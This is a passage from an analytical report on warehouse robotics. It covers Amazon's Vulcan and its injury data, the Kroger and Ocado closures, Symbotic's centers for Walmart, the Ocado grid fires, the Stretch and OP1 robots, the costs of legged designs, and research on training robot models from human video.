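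The labor saving depends more on how many people the robots need than on that gap of 19 units. A successful stow takes 11 to 14 seconds, so the 224 is probably the rate of one station. With one person feeding them, three stations would then stow about 670 items an hour, nearly three times what that person would stow by hand. At a drop rate of 3.77 percent, they would also leave 25 to 30 items an hour on the floor, or about one every two minutes. Somebody has to pick these up, and the robots need technicians too.

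Hudson and colleagues attribute much of the robot's performance to its shape. The engineers designed it for crowded shelves, and Amazon compares the result to a ruler stuck onto a hair straightener. A human stower moves the bands and the contents of the bin with one hand and inserts the item with the other, while the robot has a separate tool for each of these jobs. People are still faster at the work inside the bin, but the robot makes up most of the difference by opening the bands while it fetches the next item.

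The bands exist because Amazon's first redesign put its shelves on moving robots, but they get in the way of robot arms. The hook failed to clear the bands fully in 4.8 percent of stows, and those cases caused 19 percent of the dropped items.

### Taking items off the shelf

Warehouse towers already photograph the bins. Before the pod moves, the picking version of Vulcan uses these pictures to check whether it can identify the item, whether something is blocking it, whether there is space to move it out, and whether a suction cup could hold it. Requests that fail any of these checks go to a human picker. The others go to the robot station, where one arm hooks the bands open and another reaches in with a camera and a suction cup. The camera tracks the item as it moves, so the arm can correct itself or put back a neighboring item that is sliding out too. This feedback raised the success rate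 from 86 to 91 percent. The item drops onto a conveyor that rises to meet it, and a third kind of arm puts it in a tote. A full station has five arms and takes up the same floor space as a human picker's station.

Park and colleagues tested the system in one warehouse for about six hours each weekday from October 2024 to March 2025. They published the full tally for the last three months of the test.

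| What happened to the request | Number |
|---|---|
| Went to the robot station | 6,561 |
| System fault | 41 |
| Software found no way to open the bands | 24 |
| The bands didn't open properly | 93 |
| Software found no safe way to pick the item | 1,246 |
| The arm tried to pick the item | 5,157 |
| Pick failed | 467 |
| Pick succeeded | 4,690 |

The arm succeeded in 90.9 percent of its 5,157 attempts but filled only 71.5 percent of the 6,561 requests. Nearly all of the gap comes from the 1,246 requests that the software rejected after the bands were open, often because the item was wedged behind another or had only a narrow edge facing forward. Rejecting them was sensible, since a bad pick can pull a neighboring item onto the floor. The 90.9 percent figure is useful for improving the arm, but a warehouse manager who wants to know how much picking the station takes over from people needs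 the 71.5 percent.

The 71.5 percent success rate excludes requests that never reached the station. Without the check on the photographs, the software would have rejected more than 60 percent of picks at the shelf. Park and colleagues say the system can handle up to 80 percent of customer requests. If 80 percent passed the check and 71.5 percent of those succeeded, the robot would complete about 57 percent of all requests and people would do the rest.

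The trial was also small. The 6,561 requests over about 64 weekdays, at six hours a day, come to about 17 an hour. The arm is surely faster than that, and the station was probably idle or under repair much of the time, but the trial doesn't show that the station can keep up with a human picker for a whole shift.

When a robotic arm leaves an item for a person to pick, it is more disruptive in a goods-to-person warehouse than it would be in an aisle. The pod has to travel from the robot to a human station for that one item, which adds traffic to the floor. Amazon removed the picker's walk in 2012, but these exceptions bring back some travel, now by the pods.

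Vulcan worked at sites in Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg, Germany, in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it could do much of the work in picking and stowing, two of the most common warehouse jobs. Dresser expects wider use in 2027.

### Blue Jay and the humanoids

Amazon has also dropped a robot within about four months of announcing it. In October 2025 it introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms, for its same-day delivery sites. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented it as a way to cut repetitive work and speed up delivery. By February 25, 2026, Amazon had added a note to the same page saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, but would use the underlying technology elsewhere. Having its own warehouses lets Amazon withdraw a robot this quickly. The withdrawal also shows that a launch announcement is not reliable evidence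 of deployment.

Amazon spends much less on humanoids than on other automation. Its stake in Agility and its small trial of Digit have not led to a large order. Particle News, which summarizes other outlets' reports, also mentions tests of humanoid delivery robots. Those would work on customers' steps and garden paths, which Amazon can't rebuild, so the case for legs is stronger there than in a warehouse.

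### What Amazon expects to save

Amazon publishes no price for these machines and doesn't report robotics separately in its accounts. It is both the maker and the main customer, so there are no invoices to examine either. Unlike with Digit, outsiders can't work out a cost per hour.

Amazon's main official figure is a target of improving its cost to serve at Shreveport by 25 percent during peak periods. BTW Media points out that Amazon has not said which building it is comparing Shreveport with or how much of the gain comes from robots. Elsewhere, Amazon estimates that productivity improves by 25 percent at its next-generation sites. This is a weaker claim, because producing 25 percent more per worker hour would cut the labor cost of an item by 20 percent and its total cost by less.

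Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025) describes internal strategy documents that The New York Times obtained in October 2025. In them, Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. The team also hoped to automate 75 percent of operations. Outlook Business reports that Amazon could avoid more than 600,000 hires by 2033 and save as much as $12.6 billion between 2025 and 2027. Shreveport already needed about 25 percent fewer people than a site without the automation, and Amazon planned to copy its design at about 40 other sites.

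These are forecasts, apart from the Shreveport staffing figure, which is Amazon's own estimate. They cover jobs that Amazon would not create as its sales grow, not layoffs. The $12.6 billion appears to be the saving on wages before subtracting much of what Amazon pays for the robots. By a rough calculation, if the 160,000 avoided hires build up evenly over three years, they amount to about 240,000 years of work. The saving is then about $52,500 per year of work, or $25 an hour, which is roughly what a warehouse worker costs to employ.

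Amazon replied that the documents gave one team's perspective and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. New maintenance and engineering jobs replace some of the lost work. Amazon says Shreveport needs 30 percent more people in those roles than an earlier building did.

### Injuries

Robots that lift shelves and carts should make warehouse work safer, and some evidence supports this. Amazon reported that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries and lost-time injuries (those that cause missed work) than its other sites. It also says that between 2019 and 2025 its worldwide rate of recordable incidents fell 43 percent and its lost-time rate fell 70 percent.

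The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, instead found higher injury rates at Amazon's robotic sites. Its 2021 and 2022 reports used injury data that Amazon had submitted to the US government for 2017 to 2020. Amazon has called such findings flawed and out of date, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026).

A study by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, published in the *ILR Review* in April 2025, suggests how both sides could have a point. Severe injuries were 40 percent lower at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its traditional ones, but minor injuries linked to repetitive movement were 77 percent higher, according to a summary in *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The researchers also read Reddit posts by Amazon workers, who described the robotic sites as easier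 on the body but more mentally draining because of the pace and repetition.

With those percentages, the total number of injuries goes up at a robotic site if minor ones make up more than about a third of injuries at a traditional one. Whether robots look harmful or protective can therefore depend on whether minor injuries are counted. This doesn't explain Amazon's 2022 figures, in which total injuries were also lower at the robotic sites. Those figures cover a different year, and the robotic buildings may have differed from the others in age, products, staffing or management. The fall in injuries at Amazon since 2019 is weaker evidence about robots, because it covers every site and includes the effects of everything else the company changed in those years.

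A 2024 investigation by the Senate's health and labor committee described an internal Amazon study of people picking from the movable shelves at its robotic sites. The study linked more repetitions to a greater likelihood of back injury and gave 1,940 movements in a ten-hour shift as an upper limit. It avoids the problem of comparing unlike buildings because it compares workers by how often they repeat a motion. Amazon disputed the committee's reading and said the study's proposed remedy was ineffective. In December 2024, Amazon settled cases at ten sites with the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA. The settlement calls for risk assessments, training and trials of equipment such as adjustable workstations.

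Removing the walk made picking more repetitive, because walking used to give pickers a break between grasps. Vulcan could also make stowing more repetitive. It takes over the work that requires climbing a ladder or crouching, and Hudson and colleagues estimate that people would stow 4.5 percent faster if the robots filled the top rows. The 1,940 limit comes from picking, a different job, but a stower working at 243 units an hour would pass it in eight hours.

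## When a rebuilt warehouse does not pay: Kroger and Ocado

Amazon can keep its rebuilt warehouses busy with its own orders. Kroger, one of the largest American supermarket chains, bought highly automated warehouses from Ocado, a British company that began as an online grocer and now also sells its warehouse technology to other supermarkets. Kroger found that some of these warehouses didn't get enough orders to cover their costs.

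### A warehouse without aisles

In an Ocado warehouse, plastic bins of groceries stand in tall stacks with no aisles between them, and wheeled robots drive on a grid of rails across the top. Ocado's older sites relied on conveyor belts. The company first used the new layout, which it calls the Hive, at Andover in southern England (NH, *Ocado's First Fully Automated Distribution Center Destroyed by Fire*, 2019). Andover had two blocks of stacks, one of them chilled. Each was about 120 meters long, 80 meters wide and 6 meters high, and covered more ground than a soccer field (Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority, *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors*, 2019).

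To fetch a carton of milk, a robot stops above the right stack, lowers a gripper, pulls up the top bin and carries it to a picking station. If the milk is further down, robots first move the bins above it. At the station, a person puts the milk in the customer's bag, and a robot returns the bin to the grid. In newer centers, robot arms beside the rails also pick some groceries from one bin into another without a person.

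The division of labor is much the same as with Amazon's movable shelves, but the grid has no lanes for drive units, so it holds more stock on the same floor. It is also a more extreme redesign of the workplace, because its designers never meant anyone to walk into it.

### Twenty planned, eight built, five left

Kroger and Ocado became partners in 2018. Kroger committed to 20 automated centers across the United States, according to Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B*, but opened only eight. Three of them opened in Groveland, Florida, in June 2021, Pleasant Prairie, Wisconsin, in June 2022, and Frederick, Maryland, in June 2023, according to Supply Chain Dive. The companies stopped adding sites in 2023. In March 2024 Kroger closed three "spokes", the smaller depots where it moved orders between vehicles on the way to customers.

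At the start of 2025, Ocado still expected to open two more centers with Kroger, in Charlotte and Phoenix. Kroger then reviewed the network site by site and announced in November that it would close Groveland, Pleasant Prairie and Frederick in January 2026. The three centers had run for about four and a half, three and a half and two and a half years, respectively. USA Today reported more than 1,000 layoffs.

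Kroger took a charge of about $2.6 billion. Ryan reports in *Has Kroger Discovered the Limits of Automated Warehouses* that Kroger gave two reasons for it, the closure of three warehouses and the poor financial results of the automated network as a whole. So the figure probably includes lost value at centers that are still open, though it is sometimes described as the cost of the three closures alone.

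In December Kroger also agreed to pay Ocado $350 million for closing the three sites and dropping Charlotte. Ocado Group (2025) expected the closures to cut its fee income by about $50 million in its 2026 financial year, so the payment equals about seven years of fees from the three sites. It partly offset a serious loss for Ocado, since Kroger was the biggest customer for its warehouse technology, according to Transport Topics' *Ocado Gets $350 Million From Kroger for Warehouse Closures*.

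Kroger now relies more on its stores, where workers pick online orders from the shelves. Instacart, DoorDash and Uber Eats deliver many of these orders. Kroger ended delivery in Florida, where it had almost no supermarkets to pick from. It told investors in its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that it expected to keep most of the affected customers outside Florida. It also planned to try cheaper automation inside stores in busy markets.

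Kroger's chairman, Ron Sargent, said that DoorDash and Kroger fulfilled a million orders in their first month, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). That is about 230,000 orders a week, nearly eight times what Ocado's original Andover center handled, and Kroger reached it without putting up a building. The comparison overstates DoorDash's advantage, since many of its orders are probably a few items for that night's dinner and not a week's shopping.

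Picking orders in stores brings back the walking that the grid had removed. Kroger accepted this because the alternative had become even more expensive. It forecast that all the changes together would raise its online operating profit by about $400 million in 2026. The fees it no longer pays Ocado account for only about an eighth of that. The rest has to come from sources such as cheaper labor and delivery and better terms with partners. Some of it may be an accounting effect, because Kroger no longer records depreciation on assets it has already written off.

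By late 2026 Kroger was putting its money into stores. Sargent had complained that it spent too little on them because so much went to projects such as the fulfillment centers, and in October Kroger announced a plan to open 110 more (Wilson, 2026, *Kroger to open 110 stores; unveils three updated formats*). Ocado looked for customers elsewhere. In August 2026 it launched its first center in South Korea with the retailer Lotte, and signed up nemlig, a Danish online supermarket. ISN Magazine's *Ocado and nemlig* (2026) calls the Danish deal a new test for robotic grocery retail. It should be an easier test than Florida, because nemlig already sells groceries online and doesn't have to build a customer base from nothing.

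### Too few orders, too far apart

Kroger told investors that the three centers "haven't met operational and financial expectations". Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive who now advises retailers, told Grocery Dive that online grocery shopping never reached the level the industry had predicted during the pandemic. He also said Kroger had put the centers outside cities, where fewer people ordered and the vans had further to drive, so the centers didn't process enough orders to pay for the technology.

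Ocado's chief executive, Tim Steiner, responded that the technology had improved greatly since the early sites and that Kroger was installing newer equipment in the centers it kept. His response suggests that Kroger closed buildings of an older generation, which would be a more comfortable explanation for Ocado. But the three closed centers were not the oldest in the network, and Frederick was among the newest.

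Kroger's decisions about its other centers are the most useful evidence. According to Chain Store Age, it ordered more capacity for Detroit in 2026 and still planned to open Phoenix. Kroger probably wouldn't have bought more of the same system if the robots didn't work. The decisions better fit Fenyo's account, in which a system can make money in one city and lose money in another.

Ocado's fees make it possible to see roughly how this happens. If the three closures cost Ocado $50 million, each site paid it about $17 million a year. Andover handled a little over 30,000 orders a week before it burned down. A Kroger center with the same volume would have paid:

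$17 million / (30,000 orders × 52 weeks) = about $11 per order

At 10,000 orders a week, the same fee comes to about $33 per order. This assumes the fee doesn't change when orders fall, which is only roughly true. It also leaves out the costs of the building, the pickers and the vans.

Delivery also costs more per order when customers are spread out. Suppose, for illustration, that a van and its driver cost $40 an hour. Each delivery costs $10 if customers live close together and the driver makes four an hour, but $20 if they are spread over a wide area and the driver makes only two. The fee and the van together would cost $21 per order in the busy, compact market and $53 in the thin one. Few shoppers would pay that difference on a basket of groceries, and supermarket margins are too small to absorb it.

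Kroger also wanted faster delivery, which may have mattered as much as cost. Its chief financial officer, David Kennerley, described automated centers as suitable "when the right conditions exist" and delivery partners as a way to reach customers faster and win extra trips. A remote center suits a large order placed the day before, but a store two miles away can quickly supply someone who has run out of diapers. Kroger's online sales grew 17 percent in the quarter when it took the charge, but much of the demand may have been for quick orders, which a distant center serves badly.

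The grid's cost per order depends on how busy it is, so none of this makes it a bad machine. A Digit robot's cost similarly depends on how many shifts it works, but Agility can move an idle Digit to another customer, while a half-empty grid in Wisconsin can't be moved to Detroit.

### Symbotic's centers for Walmart

Walmart has also spent billions on rebuilt warehouses, and it is buying more. Its supplier, the American company Symbotic, automates regional distribution centers, which send goods to stores rather than homes. These centers mostly handle cases, such as a cardboard box of 24 soup cans.

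Symbotic's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for the year to September 2025, describes how a case travels through the system. Trucks deliver pallets that usually carry 40 to 120 cases each. Robot arms lift off the cases a layer at a time, and other robots separate them. Each case passes through a tunnel where cameras and sensors measure it and check it for damage. A lift carries it to one of several levels of shelving, where a mobile robot slides a fork under it and drives it to a free spot at up to 25 miles an hour. When a store needs the case, a robot brings it out and two arms stack it on a mixed pallet. Together the arms place about 1,800 cases an hour. The software can arrange a pallet to match one aisle of one store, so that staff can unpack it quickly.

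Symbotic reported that its systems shipped more than eight million cases a day, with no reported errors. The company's figures don't cover how often a person had to step in, and workers still repair or reject damaged cases. Symbotic says its case system can approach running with no people at all.

The machines are expensive. According to EconoTimes' *Walmart Commits About $6 Billion to Expanded Symbotic Automation Agreement*, a 2022 contract change covered all 42 of Walmart's regional centers and added about $6.1 billion to Symbotic's backlog of undelivered work. That averages about $145 million a center, which probably understates the price because some orders came earlier. In October 2026 Walmart committed about $6 billion more, for added automation at 25 of the centers, some sites elsewhere in the Americas and $125 million of development work. If nearly all of it went to the 25 centers,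 each would get up to $235 million. Fees for software, maintenance and spare parts are extra.

So Walmart is succeeding because its work suits the machines better, not because it got them at a bargain. Its stores need restocking every day, Walmart itself decides which center supplies which store, and a truck carries many pallets to a single address. The goods are also easier to handle, since a robot can slide a fork under almost any case but has to grasp a bag of spinach and a bottle of oil in different ways. Because of these differences, comparing Walmart with Kroger does not isolate the effect of volume.

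Walmart's repeat order is decent evidence that the system pays for itself, but Walmart is also a Symbotic shareholder and sold it a robotics business in 2025. Neither company publishes what Walmart saves per case. Symbotic made $133 million on sales of $2.8 billion in the year to September 2026, its first full year of profit, according to *Walmart's Robot Warehouse Partner Symbotic Just Had Its First Profitable Year* (Ehsan, 2026). Only $28 million of that profit belonged to ordinary shareholders. Hunterbrook, an investigative outlet with its own investment fund, hired a forensic accountant who found seven warning signs in Symbotic's earlier accounts, and Hunterbrook concluded that investors couldn't trust the company's projections for 2025. Symbotic was still paying to fix its financial controls in 2026.

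Symbotic is now moving into automated picking of online grocery orders, which Kroger could not make pay. Its smaller system does this at the store, close to the customer, and a person takes the items out of the bins. Walmart is putting the new version in two stores. An order for 400 stores, which Walmart has not placed, would be worth more than $5 billion, or at least $12.5 million a store. Delivery drives would be short, but each machine would depend on orders from one neighborhood.

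### The fires at Andover and Erith

Besides its need for orders, a dense grid is vulnerable to fire. At 1:41 a.m. on February 5, 2019, an electrical fault in a charging unit at Andover set fire to the plastic lid of a robot. The air-sampling system failed to detect the smoke early. An engineer saw the fire at 2:15, and staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff then turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. They called the fire service only about an hour after the fire had started.

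Firefighters from seven services fought the blaze for four days and lost the whole building. The fire was deep inside a block packed with groceries and plastic, with no aisles to reach it by. In an ordinary warehouse, the aisles that forklifts use also keep the racks apart. In its follow-up report, *Presentation* (2019), Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority concluded that firefighters could not have saved the building once the fire had taken hold. The fire service was judging its own work, but the failure of foam, water jets and high-pressure lances supports its conclusion. The outcome might have been different if the detector had not failed and people had made better decisions in the first hour.

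The fire cost Ocado about £100 million, and BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019) reports that the site had provided 10 percent of the company's capacity. Ocado removed the plastic lids from its robots and added heat sensors and more smoke detectors at its other centers. It later rebuilt Andover, again with hundreds of robots on a grid.

On July 16, 2021, about 100 firefighters were called to a fire on the grid at Erith, in southeast London. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) reported that the London Fire Brigade said at first that the cause was unclear. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed the fire to a collision between three robots. This time staff evacuated, the sprinklers worked and nobody was hurt. Ocado said the fire damaged less than 1 percent of the grid and credited the changes it had made after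 Andover. The grid began sending out orders again the following week. This is Ocado's own account, though it would be hard to fake such a quick restart.

Keeping people off the grid protects them from the robots, and if one robot breaks, hundreds of others can do its work, but there is no backup for the grid itself. While Erith was closed, Ocado could send some of Erith's orders to other centers around London and beyond. Kroger's centers were hundreds of miles apart, so if a fire had closed one, Kroger would have had to rely on its stores, and it had almost no stores in Florida.

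## Robots with arms but no legs: truck unloading and packing

Kroger could not move its half-empty grids to busier cities. Some robot makers avoid that problem with machines that roll into an existing building, start work within days and can be moved out later. Stretch, which unloads trucks, and OP1, which packs online orders, have arms but no legs.

### How Stretch empties a trailer

Shippers often stack boxes on the floor of a trailer or shipping container without pallets, so someone has to lift each box out. Automated Warehouse's *From case unloading to picking and beyond with DHL and Boston Dynamics* reports that DHL Supply Chain, a large warehouse operator, spends more than 10 percent of its labor on unloading. The boxes can be heavy, and in summer the air inside a container can pass 38°C.

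Boston Dynamics, a robot maker that Hyundai owns, developed Stretch for this job with DHL. It has a wheeled base about the size of a pallet, one arm with seven joints, and a suction-cup gripper. A separate mast holds the cameras.

A worker drives Stretch to the dock door with a handheld controller and starts it in front of a telescopic conveyor. The cameras photograph the wall of boxes, and a vision model identifies each box. Software chooses one, and the arm grips it and sets it on the conveyor. Because the mast turns independently of the arm, Stretch can look for the next box while it puts down the last one. As the trailer empties, the robot moves deeper and signals the conveyor to extend behind it. It also picks up boxes that fall. When the trailer is empty, the robot backs out, and a worker drives it to the next door.

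When the load allows, the arm picks up two or more boxes at once and sets them down separately. It can also turn each box so that its label faces a scanner further along the conveyor.

Stretch is limited mostly by the kinds of boxes it can handle. Boston Dynamics' *Heavy Lifting for Peak Throughput* (2026) lists rectangular cardboard cases with taped or glued flaps, sides of 15 to 91 centimeters, and a weight of up to 23 kilograms. Stretch calls a worker if a box has burst open or lost its tape. Tim Tetzlaff of DHL said it can't unload some containers, such as those full of canoes or ironing boards.

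Installing Stretch requires very little change to the building. Boston Dynamics promises installation in five days or fewer, and the robot works with common makes of telescopic conveyor. A warehouse without such a conveyor would have to buy one. DHL also puts a light fence around the robot.

### Fifty million boxes

In December 2026 Boston Dynamics announced that its Stretch robots had unloaded more than 50 million boxes and were handling about 800,000 a week. Robotics and Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) lists eleven customers, including DHL, Gap and Maersk. The box counts are the company's own, but at that rate the fleet unloads more than 100,000 boxes a day, while GXO's Digits took well over a year to move 100,000 totes.

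Boston Dynamics quotes 600 to 800 boxes an hour, with a maximum of 1,000. Tetzlaff put the rate at 700 and said that a person may be faster for the first hour but can't keep that up. The long-run average is probably lower. 송 (2026), in *보스턴 다이내믹스 스트레치, 5,000만 상자 하역 돌파…주당 80만 상자를 로봇이 내린다*, reports more than 100,000 operating hours, which gives:

50 million boxes / 100,000 hours = 500 boxes per hour

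Both totals are minimums, and the hours may include driving and waiting, so 500 is a rough figure, but it is still better for planning than the maximum. 송 also gives the total weight as about 485,000 tonnes, so the average box weighs a little under 10 kilograms, less than half the limit.

The average Stretch probably works much less than the 16 hours a day that its battery allows. At 500 boxes an hour, the weekly total of 800,000 takes 1,600 hours, which 20 robots could do on two shifts, five days a week. DHL alone had 10 robots in June 2025 and planned to have 20 by the end of that year, and there are ten other named customers. A robot that only unloads trucks has nothing to do between arrivals.

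DHL plans to keep Stretch busy by also using it for case picking, which means collecting whole boxes from around the warehouse and stacking them on a pallet. Case picking takes up 15 percent of the company's labor. Stretch would have to drive through the aisles, find the right product and avoid putting laundry detergent on top of potato chips. Boston Dynamics now offers software for this, and DHL plans to have more than 1,000 Stretch robots by 2030. New software can therefore also keep a specialized robot busy, as long as its one arm and suction gripper suit the new work.

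The changes in the second-generation Stretch, which Boston Dynamics showed in November 2026, suggest some of what stops the first. Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics a conçu Stretch Gen 2 pour des performances fiables* (2026) reports that engineers removed 81 percent of the internal wiring, about 800 meters, because moving cables wear out. They lowered and recessed the emergency stop button, and changed the outer panels so that a falling box no longer breaks one or triggers a safety stop. Replacing a drive wheel unit now takes about an hour instead of a day. Boston Dynamics has published neither a price nor an intervention rate, so outsiders can't compare the robot's cost per box with a person's.

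At Stretch's launch, Boston Dynamics told The Robot Report that the robot slows down when people approach and stops if they come closer. DHL still had its fence in 2025, though it was working with Boston Dynamics to replace it with a virtual boundary. Stretch weighs 1,300 kilograms and swings heavy boxes quickly, and it would unload fewer of them if it slowed for every passerby.

### Two arms at a packing table

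Ultra Robotics, a Brooklyn company, makes a robot called OP1. Deutscher (2026), in *Warehouse robot maker Ultra Robotics bags $62M*, compares it to a humanoid attached to the end of an ordinary robotic arm. OP1 has two arms of its own, with grippers shaped like forklift prongs, and can reach ten feet up or pick an item off the floor. It sorts mixed goods into bins, gathers the items for an order, puts them in a bag or envelope, seals it and adds the label.

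OP1 doesn't move around on its own. Workers roll it into place, lock its wheels, and plug it into a standard wall outlet and the local network. Ultra says setup takes a few hours. Nexithon Technologies' *Ultra's $62M Bet* (2026) lists a footprint of 5 by 5 feet, a work area of up to 10 by 10 feet, and a payload of 10 pounds per arm.

Customers pay an integration fee and then a monthly rate for hardware, software and support. Ultra hasn't published either amount, but its claim of up to 1,000 items a day puts a rough ceiling on what a customer should pay. If a packer handles 60 items an hour and costs $25 an hour in wages and benefits, packing 1,000 items costs about $417, or roughly $9,200 over a month of 22 working days. A site that packs 300 items a day could justify paying less than a third of that.

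Ultra reports packing more than 500,000 orders at sites in four states. If each order held one item, one robot working at its maximum rate could pack them in 500 days, and ten robots could do it in ten weeks, working only weekdays. The work was for paying customers, but the total is small compared with Stretch's.

### What legs add and what they cost

Boston Dynamics tried bodies with more human parts before it settled on Stretch. In 2016 it released a video of its humanoid, Atlas, lifting boxes, and warehouse companies called to ask if they could buy one. Engineers then built Handle, which had Atlas's torso and arms, but legs that ended in wheels. The second version had a single arm with a suction gripper and a heavy tail as a counterweight. It could ride down staircases, but it needed too many movements to balance and get into position. Boston Dynamics quotes an engineer, Arash Ushani,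 who compared it to doing warehouse work on roller blades. In 2019 the team gave up balancing and put the arm on a wide, heavy base.

This is good evidence about moving boxes on flat floors, because one company with a lot of experience of legs tried both kinds of body on the same task. It says less about other places. Besides climbing steps, a robot with legs can work with a small footprint, for a reason that a short calculation shows. A machine that can't lean or step stays upright only while

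load × distance beyond the edge of the base < machine's weight × distance from its center to the edge

A 60-kilogram robot on a base 40 centimeters wide is at its tipping point when it holds a 20-kilogram box 80 centimeters from its center. The box is 60 centimeters beyond the edge of the base and the robot's center is 20 centimeters inside it, so the two balance (20 × 60 = 60 × 20). A person would lean back, but a wheeled robot needs a wider base, a heavier one or a shorter reach. Stretch's base measures 1 by 1.25 meters, which works in a trailer but not in a cramped stockroom. The robot's weight could also rule out some upper floors and small lifts.

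Legs make it harder to keep a robot powered. Stretch runs for up to 16 hours on a charge because its base can carry a very large battery, while Digit 5 will have to stop and charge about a dozen times in a 20-hour day. Legs also have joints, motors and sensors that can fail, which a locked base like OP1's doesn't have.

Then there are falls. The energy a falling body releases is its mass times gravity times the height its center drops. If Digit 5's center of mass is about 0.9 meters up, a fall from standing releases up to:

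129 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.9 m = about 1,140 joules

That is about the same as five 50-pound boxes dropped from one meter. Stretch and OP1 can still hit somebody with an arm, but they stay upright when the power goes off.

Digit 5 should lift 50 pounds, as much as Stretch. But Stretch can hold a box more than six feet from its base and do that hundreds of times an hour, while a walking robot has to move its whole body to each box. Legs add very little at a warehouse dock or packing table. Boston Dynamics, which makes Stretch, still sees a use for legs. It sells a new electric Atlas on the argument that a humanoid suits a world designed for people.

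### Learning by watching people

A better argument for a human shape, unrelated to buildings, is that a robot that resembles a person may be easier to teach because it can learn from recordings of people.

Developers usually build a vision-language-action model in stages. They start with a network that has already learned to connect pictures and words from a huge collection of images and text. Then they add robot demonstrations. A person steers the robot by teleoperation through a task, such as putting a cup in a box, while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the arms and the movements that the person commands. The network learns to predict those movements:

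predicted movement = model(camera images, arm positions, written instruction)

Training adjusts the model to shrink the gap between predicted and recorded movements. Finally, the developers train it further on demonstrations of the customer's task. Ultra's models learned from teleoperation this way and choose new arm positions ten times a second, according to Deep Tech Week's *Ultra*.

Teleoperation is slow and expensive because every hour of data requires a robot and an hour of someone's time. People already do the same tasks billions of times a day, and a head-mounted camera can film them cheaply. But video shows only where the hand went, not the commands a robot would need, so software has to estimate the hand's position in three dimensions and translate it into robot movements.

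Translating human movements into robot movements is simplest when the bodies match. With a humanoid, the human wrist becomes the robot's wrist, each finger becomes a finger, and a camera in the head sees the work from about the height of a person's eyes. With a two-jaw gripper, the gap between thumb and forefinger can set the gap between the jaws, but the movements of the other three fingers are lost. A suction cup can copy hardly anything the hand does. The robot maker Figure relies on this argument, and in 2025 it began collecting video of people in their homes to train its humanoid.

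### Skills that move between bodies

The advantage shrinks if one model can carry what it learns from one body to another. In 2023, researchers from many laboratories pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot in *Open X-Embodiment*. They tested a Google robot on skills that appeared in a smaller arm's recordings but not in its own. A model trained without the pooled data succeeded 27 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for one trained with it. Removing the smaller arm's recordings lowered the rate to 43 percent, which means much of the gain came from them. However, both robots had two-jaw grippers, which made this a fairly easy transfer.

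Google DeepMind went further in 2025 with *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a single model that controls a pair of table-mounted arms, a second two-armed robot and Apptronik's humanoid Apollo. Skills demonstrated only on the table-mounted arms also worked on Apollo, and vice versa. Google scored the robots largely on how far they got through each task, so the results don't directly give a failure rate for warehouse work.

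Moving skills from people to robots is harder. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch, Darpinian and colleagues at Physical Intelligence (2025) treated people as one more kind of robot. They trained a model on videos of people doing tasks, with their hands tracked, together with recordings from robots with two-jaw grippers. In one test, the robots had only ever put eggs into cartons, while the people had sorted them by color. Adding the human videos raised the robots' sorting accuracy from 57 percent, not much better than chance, to 78 percent. Across the tests, the videos roughly doubled performance on things that only people had demonstrated, but only when the model had first trained on a large and varied set of robot data. The videos helped robots with no fingers, which weakens the case for a human-like body.

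*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) gives the human shape more support. The researchers trained a model on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video of people, then on a smaller amount of robot data. On a robot hand with 22 movable joints, its average success rate was 54 percent higher than that of a model that had not seen the videos. The skills also carried over to simpler hands. A human-like hand can therefore use more of the video, but this benefit comes from the hand and would be the same on a wheeled base.

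Another way to match human and robot bodies is to have people use the robot's hand. In *Universal Manipulation Interface*, Chi and colleagues (2024) recorded people working with a handheld two-jaw gripper fitted with a camera. A model trained on a cup-arranging task succeeded in all 20 trials on one make of robot arm and in 18 of 20 on another. Recording required no robot and no step to convert finger movements into gripper movements. However, people have to carry the gripper, so the method can't use the videos people already make.

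Ultra, like Robot.com, uses models from Physical Intelligence, so both companies get many of the benefits of general learning without a humanoid.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, thinks video can't teach dexterity to any robot, whatever its shape. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he begins with the human sense of touch. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In experiments by the physiologist Roland Johansson, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match, although they could still see it and move every finger.

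A video of somebody lighting a match records none of those sensations, so a model trained on video has to learn the movements without the signals that guided them. Brooks argues that more data alone won't solve this, because the successes in speech and language depended on decades of work on how to capture and represent the right signals. Engineers know how to record sound in a form that keeps what a listener needs, but nobody has an equivalent for touch. Brooks co-founded Robust.AI, which sells wheeled robots to warehouses, so he has a commercial interest too.

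One response to this problem is to give robots a sense of touch. Pulkit Agrawal of Eka Robotics, which builds robots that sense force as well as see, says that vision shows a robot only "roughly where the object is" (Dina, 2026, *Eka Robotics raises $150M for robots that grip by feel*). Figure has put touch sensors in its newer robot's fingertips, which it says can detect a weight of three grams. Sensors on the robot don't add touch to the videos, however, so they help most with data that the robots collect themselves.

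Another reply is that many jobs require much less sense of touch than lighting a match. Robots guided only by cameras can already fold laundry. Stretch has handled 50 million boxes with suction cups, and Amazon's Vulcan measures force through a pair of paddles. If Brooks is right, the hard cases are things like tangled cables and thin plastic bags, and a humanoid whose fingers have no sense of touch would handle them no better than a two-jaw gripper.

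### Thirty bags at a Siemens factory

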